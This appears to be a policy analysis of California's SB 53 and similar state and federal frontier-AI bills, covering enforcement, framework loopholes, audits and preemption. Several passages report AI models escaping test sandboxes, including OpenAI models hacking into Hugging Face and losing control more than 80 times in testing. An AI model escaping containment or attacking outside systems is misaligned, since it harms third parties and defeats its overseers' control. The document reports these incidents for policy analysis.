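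OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, it pointed to the model's safety report, where it had explained that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It also said it was confident it had complied with the law.

Ambiguous wording is a poor basis for a penalty, and OpenAI did publish its interpretation with the model. But a promise hardly restricts a company that can decide what it means on the day it releases a model. OpenAI's system card also says that GPT-5.3-Codex can take on long-running tasks involving research and tool use. Those tasks may fall short of what the framework means by long-range autonomy, but OpenAI's answer depends on that fine distinction, and the company would have to show what separates the two.

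OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, so it seems to have chosen the higher class out of caution. If it had chosen a lower class, the Midas Project would have had much less to complain about. Penalties in cases like this could therefore lead companies to classify their models less cautiously.

California is not known to have acted on the complaint. Three months after the complaint, OpenAI published the separate framework that now serves as its legal document. No public evidence connects the two events, but anyone making a similar complaint today would have to start with the newer framework.

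### The Attorney General's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the subpoena sought more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

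The evidence suggests that Bonta's investigation of OpenAI is based on laws other than SB 53. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, Bonta said when the investigation began that he was watching whether the AI industry complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. The list does not include SB 53. The summary also mentions a binding 2025 agreement in which OpenAI made security commitments to Bonta in return for approval of its corporate restructuring.

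California Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large. It does not cite SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law allows claims based on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case.

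SB 53's duty to report incidents almost certainly did not prompt the investigation. An official from the Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI had disclosed the hack itself, and Hugging Face had announced it before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

Other parts of SB 53 are closer to what Bonta alleges. The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies and of misleading the public about its safeguards, and SB 53 forbids large developers to do either when catastrophic risk is involved. Bonta probably relied on older laws partly because they offer stronger remedies. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices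 and give up any profits from them. SB 53 relies on modest fines.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit, which is only weeks old, "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages, but Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

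Officials elsewhere acted without any law like SB 53. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the same hack, and Duball cites reports of a federal inquiry into several developers. The European Commission has also questioned OpenAI. OpenAI would probably have faced an investigation in 2026 even if Newsom had vetoed SB 53.

### Why a leading developer drew the most scrutiny

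The best-documented official action over frontier safety in SB 53's first year has therefore been against a leading developer with a published framework. On a simple reading, this counts against the prediction that laggards would bear the burden. There are at least three possible explanations, and they have different consequences for the argument.

The first reading is that the law does burden leaders. OpenAI had published precise promises, so the Midas Project could compare its conduct with them. OpenAI may have foreseen this. Fortune (2026) reports that it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, although Brookings had described it as not opposing the law. But the lawsuit is weak support for this reading, because it rests mainly on laws that apply to every business in California. Only the Midas Project's complaint is clearly about SB 53, and it has led to no known penalty.

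A leader may also have more incidents because it trains more capable models and tests them more often. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 cases came from 10,000 risky tests, and that a smaller rival lost control 16 times in 1,000. The rival would have lost control twice as often per test but had only a fifth as many incidents. A reader can learn little about who lags from a count of investigations or incidents without also knowing how much testing each company did.

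The third possibility is that laggards are harder to see. In late July OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed such escapes, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that the others might have had escapes they had not disclosed. Meta, which had been one of the silent companies, disclosed one within days.

Outsiders also know about OpenAI's failures partly because the company allowed METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate the escape. According to Mission Local, the investigation covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity weeks earlier, and the groups agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. A developer that allowed no outside investigation would have avoided even this much publicity.

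Bonta has investigated one company with a low grade, xAI, over the sexual images, and in February he told Reuters that he was building a programme to hold AI companies to account (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). In both cases his office acted after harm had become public. That pattern fits the second and third explanations better than the first. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned of something similar. It argued that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A company that lags without drawing attention therefore faces little risk of enforcement until something goes wrong.

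### Questions California has not settled

A November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, with Scott Singer as lead writer, judges SB 53 by a different standard. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasons for them, and the government checks their claims. By that standard, SB 53 could succeed without changing any company's conduct if officials learned something new from it.

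Ziosi and colleagues identify several choices California still has to make in carrying out the law, and three of them limit any test of the prediction. One is which companies the law should cover. Researchers cannot compare covered companies with the rest if the state has not said clearly which are covered, and it is uncertain, for example, whether Microsoft and Amazon are.

Officials also decide, after SB 53 has passed, how detailed a framework must be. Accepting short, general documents would favour laggards, while demanding more detail would shift the burden toward them. Whether the law mainly binds laggards therefore depends partly on this decision.

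The third concerns how officials should sort information about incidents and decide which are serious. Ziosi and colleagues think California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and the Hugging Face case supports their view. The Office of Emergency Services takes a narrower view, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

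Some of the people behind the Carnegie report have a stake in the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, helped lead the expert group that first proposed "trust but verify" to Newsom. After working on the report, Cuéllar joined Anthropic, fellow writer Michael Chen joined the Office of Emergency Services, and adviser Dean Ball joined OpenAI. Their expertise is a reason to take the report seriously, but they are not detached judges of whether the approach is sound.

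By 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing yearly summaries of critical incidents, and the Attorney General must begin reporting on whistleblowers' disclosures, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). These will be the first official data, but they will be anonymous, so they will not show whether the reports came from companies that led on safety or from those that lagged. A summary with no incidents could mean either that nothing met the reporting threshold or that companies had failed to report. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that reviewed SB 53, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

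## Keeping the legal minimum from being too low or out of date

A company can comply fully with SB 53 and still do little to prevent a catastrophe. Governor Newsom has said that the law "does a little, not enough", and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, quotes him in arguing against SB 53 as a federal model. A law that codifies common practice can fail because a company publishes an empty framework, weakens a good one, makes claims that nobody checks, or is not covered by the law. Most of the remedies would require more than companies do now, including those that already do the most.

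### An empty framework

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that nothing in SB 53 prevents a large company from saying, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" because it thinks them unimportant. This is slightly exaggerated, since the company would have to address each of the statute's ten topics, but a sentence or two on each might be enough. The group's more serious point is that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use.

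A framework is empty if nothing a company does could violate it. For example, a company can do almost anything and still keep a promise to "consider biological risks before release." A promise to withhold any model scoring above 60% on a named test until a named officer approves the safeguards is specific enough that a violation would be clear. Readers can check a framework by asking what the company would have to do to violate each sentence.

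The usual remedy is a minimum standard. The group wants a federal agency to have the power to set one, drawing on the best practices in companies' own commitments. Such a standard would still codify existing practice, but that of the best companies rather than the majority. Even that might not be demanding, since CSIS cites ratings by SaferAI, a nonprofit, which judged risk management weak or very weak at every company it rated and gave the best company 34%.

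Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* objects that SB 53 does not define an adequate risk assessment or stop a company from releasing a model that fails the company's own tests. A company's framework could forbid such a release, but the company decides whether to include that rule. The essay scores the law an average of 1.75 out of 5 on four principles. The criticism is more useful than the score, because the lowest mark is for ignoring training data, which California covers in a separate law, AB 2013. A companion table, Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, rates the law on ten principles and has the same weakness, since one of its two zeros is also for training data.

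The essay also points out that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and that food labels have not solved obesity. These examples show that disclosure is not enough, but showing that it has no effect would require comparing places with and without it.

### Lawful weakening

SB 53 allows a company to replace its framework with a less strict one, as long as it publishes and justifies the change within 30 days. Suppose a company raises a danger threshold on 1 March and on 2 March releases a model that the old threshold would have held back. It could meet the deadline by publishing the change on 31 March, four weeks after the release. The report on the model might reveal the change sooner, but only if the company's summary of its risk assessments mentioned the threshold.

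A promise that disappears shortly before a release it would have blocked is the sign of this failure. Detecting it requires dated copies of every version, which watchdog groups can keep. Some deletions are harmless, since a company may drop a test that is no longer useful, but its justification should then name the replacement. Even a company that supports regulation may retreat, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it removed its promise to pause, although that promise was in a voluntary policy.

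A minimum standard would also help, because a company could not go below it. A more modest remedy would be to require the company to publish any weaker version before it takes effect. The company could still go ahead, but its employees, its customers and state officials would have time to object.

### Claims that nobody checks

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework, but officials have no regular way to check whether it does. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore expects enforcement only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes the experts Newsom commissioned, who used the tobacco industry to show that companies can distort public understanding even when good evidence is available. The experts concluded that transparency also needs independent verification.

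A safety claim is a warning sign when all the evidence for it comes from the company. If a developer reports that specialists spent 400 hours trying to misuse its model and found nothing serious, an outsider cannot tell who the specialists were, what they tried or whether they really spent 400 hours.

Legislators have three main remedies. They can require a yearly audit, as Illinois has done. They can rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers' safety work, which CSIS says Virginia and Connecticut have recently written into law. Or they can send in government evaluators. All three depend on having enough competent people. CSIS worries that the Illinois law, which also places duties on auditors, could discourage the independent researchers who do much of this work, because they could face penalties.

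Auditors can fairly easily check whether a company ran the tests it described, but it is much harder for them to judge whether the tests were any good, and they may have no agreed standard for doing so.

### Capable models outside the law

SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A company two years behind the leaders could then match a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 using about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2027, a ninth of the threshold. A fixed threshold therefore tends to cover the leaders and miss the companies behind them, even though the argument about laggards depends on covering those companies.

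DeepSeek, whose models fall below the threshold by public estimates, is the usual example. It reportedly spent only about $6 million on its R1 model, but CSIS notes that the computing that led to R1 seems to have cost much more in total.

Legislators have tried several ways to close the gap. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act also covered models made by distillation if the computing cost at least $5 million. The legislature removed this clause, and CSIS suggests it did so because developers might build small, dangerous models by other methods. A pending Michigan bill uses spending instead of operations as its threshold. It would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million on all its models over the previous 12 months, which would include the cost of failed experiments. An early draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney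 general to alert the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous, but covering them would have taken a new law. The EU's AI Office can designate a smaller model directly, which is faster but gives officials more discretion.

A state also has little power over a developer with no staff or assets in the country. If DeepSeek crossed both of California's thresholds and ignored the law, the state might win a penalty but never collect it, and Californians could still download the model. A legislature could put duties on American companies that host or build on such models, but CSIS warns that extending duties along the supply chain could burden small businesses disproportionately.

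The clearest sign that a law covers too few models is a model outside the law that scores as high as covered ones on tests of dangerous capabilities. Officials can detect this only if someone runs those tests on models whose developers have no duty to report.

### The case for a modest law

Supporters can concede much of this and still defend SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment argued in a report that requiring disclosure now will give legislators more evidence when they consider stricter rules. CSIS adds that disclosure duties continue for as long as a company operates, whereas a licence or a pre-release test applies at a single point in a model's life.

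A modest law is also easier to pass. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes its requirement for a way to shut a model down completely. But one state's modest law can weaken a stronger one elsewhere. CSIS describes a possible "lock-in effect", in which the final version of SB 53 became a benchmark and bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it. Illinois then added audits to the same template, so the benchmark did not prevent stricter rules.

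The third argument is that nobody yet knows enough to write good standards. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, says in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers whom the government holds accountable for real results. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which CSIS cites, lends the argument some support. It found that skilled attackers can often get past current safeguards and that the practical effect of many protections is uncertain. A law that prescribed today's safeguards in detail might make companies spend money on measures that fail.

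This is a good reason not to fix particular methods, but it does not justify leaving every decision about release to the developer. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a group of vetted organisations because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. CSIS observes that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have released the model. In June the federal government used export controls to block foreigners' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. So officials had some power, but it came from trade law and depended on users' nationality rather than the model's safety.

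The case for starting with a modest law also depends on legislators revisiting it. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that many state legislatures, including California's, pass hundreds of substantive bills a year and can correct a weak law, but updating a federal law can take years even when most people agree on the change. A modest state law is therefore easier to defend than a modest federal law that prevents states from going further.

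### What New York kept and what it dropped

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and to avoid releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A court could then have found a thin protocol unreasonable even if the company had followed it.

That version never took effect. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that it be amended, objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The final text no longer requires companies to withhold high-risk models. It also lacks the whistleblower protections in an early draft, which makes it weaker than SB 53 in that respect.

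According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York and California now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. The two laws also use the same computing and revenue thresholds. So from January 2027, the RAISE Act will follow common practice about as closely as SB 53 does, and its publishing duties will bind hardly anyone new. But all covered companies, including the leaders, will have to adjust to its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

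New York's most important addition is a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules and shares enforcement with the attorney general. If the office used its rulemaking power to define what a framework must contain, New York could raise its minimum without another vote of the legislature. The extent of that power won't be clear until the office writes its first rules. Davis Polk notes that the office can also accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, which would reduce duplicate reporting for companies.

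### Audits in Illinois

Illinois copied the same template in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). DLA Piper (2026) finds the three state laws very similar in scope and substance, with Illinois's audit requirement as the prominent exception. From January 2028, a developer with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

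Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law's audit requirement as part of a wider shift from self-reporting to verification. Judging by the December 2025 safety index, the requirement clearly went beyond common practice when Governor Pritzker signed the law in July 2026. On that evidence, it is a new obligation for every large developer, for Anthropic and OpenAI as much as for Meta.

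This may no longer be true by 2028. The White House accord of September 2026 included a promise to appoint external auditors, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire them by 31 December. If most comply, the Illinois duty will codify a common practice when it begins, and it will newly bind only the companies that did not comply. Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the accord, could be among them if they have trained large enough models.

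### A two-page framework under three laws

A hypothetical company has revenue of $600 million and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Its safety framework, which it follows exactly, is two pages long and gives each required topic a sentence or two. The company promises to run one set of automated tests for biological and cyber risks before each release, and to have a senior manager read the results. It will withhold a model only if the tests show that the model can carry out a complete attack unaided. It uses no outside evaluators and protects its model weights with ordinary office security.

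**Under SB 53** the company probably complies, because it has addressed the required topics and follows its own rules. If its tests then show that a new model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, but not enough for a complete attack, the company may still release the model, provided it summarises the result in the transparency report and discloses that no outsider was involved. The attorney general's best argument would be that two pages do not describe the company's approach in enough detail, but California has not settled how much detail it expects.

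The result is the same under the RAISE Act for now, because the framework and the report must meet the same requirements. The company's position would change if New York's new office issued a rule on minimum content. The company could well have lost under the version the legislature passed in June 2025, because a court might have found both the protocol and the release unreasonable.

As Wilson Sonsini points out, the Illinois law's framework requirement does not apply to the company until January 2028, when the audit requirement also starts. An auditor would then read the two pages, confirm that the company ran its tests and that the manager read the results, and probably report that the company complied. The audit would show that the company's claims were true but would not improve the framework, and the company could advertise a favourable report.

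Suppose the two-page company has made four promises that an auditor can check, and a more ambitious rival has made 40. If each company has a 98% chance of keeping any one promise in a given year, and the chances are independent, the two-page company has a 92% chance (0.98⁴) of keeping all its promises that year, and the rival has a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰). The auditor would find at least one breach at the rival, the more careful company, in more than half of all years, and at the two-page company in about one year in 13.

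Auditing without a minimum standard can therefore punish the wrong company. Illinois could reduce this problem by having its auditors distinguish serious breaches from trivial ones and comment on how much each framework promises. A minimum standard would reduce it further, because the company with the two-page framework would have more promises to keep.

### Fifty sets of rules or one

Other critics think even modest state laws demand too much, because a company may have to comply with many at once. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 conflicting state ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflicted with that goal.

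The cost of complying with a patchwork of state laws depends on how much the laws differ. In the earlier example, a leading company spent 30 staff-weeks, or $300,000, on its first year under SB 53. Suppose all 50 states passed laws. If the company could reuse its documents, and each law after the first took three more staff-weeks, the total would be 177 staff-weeks, or $1.77 million. That is 0.35% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million. If every state required separate work, the total would be 1,500 staff-weeks, or $15 million, which is 3% of revenue.

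The frontier safety laws so far are much closer to the cheaper case. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states use the same core template, and Illinois has barred its own cities and counties from adding local AI rules. The complaint about discordant standards is stronger for the hundreds of other state AI bills, which cover a wide range of subjects. It would also become stronger for frontier safety if New York's rules and the Illinois audits made the three laws diverge.

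Federal politicians have tried several times to override state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. The executive order then set up a task force to sue states and threatened some of their federal funding. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has opposed every such move since that order and contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. Congress can override state laws by statute, so the bills there matter more than the order.

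In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which combined federal duties much like those in the state laws with a three-year override of some state laws. The override covered only state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft. In a statement carried by ArcaMax, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that it would turn a floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling.

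The two representatives introduced a revised version in July as the FRONTIER Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that this version's override had no end date and would take effect immediately, while the private verifiers meant to check companies' safety would take years to establish. In the meantime, companies would have had neither state duties nor a working federal check. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that paired an override with much stronger federal oversight, including a duty of care for AI companies and the power to block unsafe models.

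Anthropic also circulated a draft federal bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could forestall stronger regulation later. This is a critic's reading of a leaked draft, but a leading company can gain from a federal minimum close to what it already does, particularly if Congress then sees no need for further legislation.

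### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three substantial proposals before it, none of which would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, describes that bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

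| Law or bill | Minimum safety standard | Outside check | Official power to block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None | None required | No |
| RAISE Act, final version | None, unless the new office writes one | None required | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | Yearly audit from 2028 | No |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal standard | Independent verification organisations | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Approval required before release | Independent verification organisations | Yes |
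| SAFE AI Act, draft | Set by the government | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes |

The revised **FRONTIER Act**, which Trahan now leads without Obernolte's formal support, is the least prescriptive. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the original bill text, defined catastrophic risk by the familiar thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The bill's framework provisions stay close to common practice, but outside verification and the power to block a model would be new for every covered company.

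Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. But five of the seven large American developers had agreed only to let the government test their models, not to wait for its permission to release them. A law that made only testing compulsory would mainly bind Meta and Amazon, neither of which is known to have agreed to testing, while compulsory approval would bind all seven.

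The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The federal testing centre, CAISI, could also require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. Such limits would affect frontier companies first and might barely affect a company that is behind and progressing slowly.

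Supporters of the SAFE AI Act therefore have to show that the risk to third parties justifies the burden on everyone, rather than rely on the claim that most developers already do what it requires. Jacobs makes this argument by pointing to models that have broken out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems.

Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the main safety standards would begin in September 2028, eight months after the first Illinois audits fall due.
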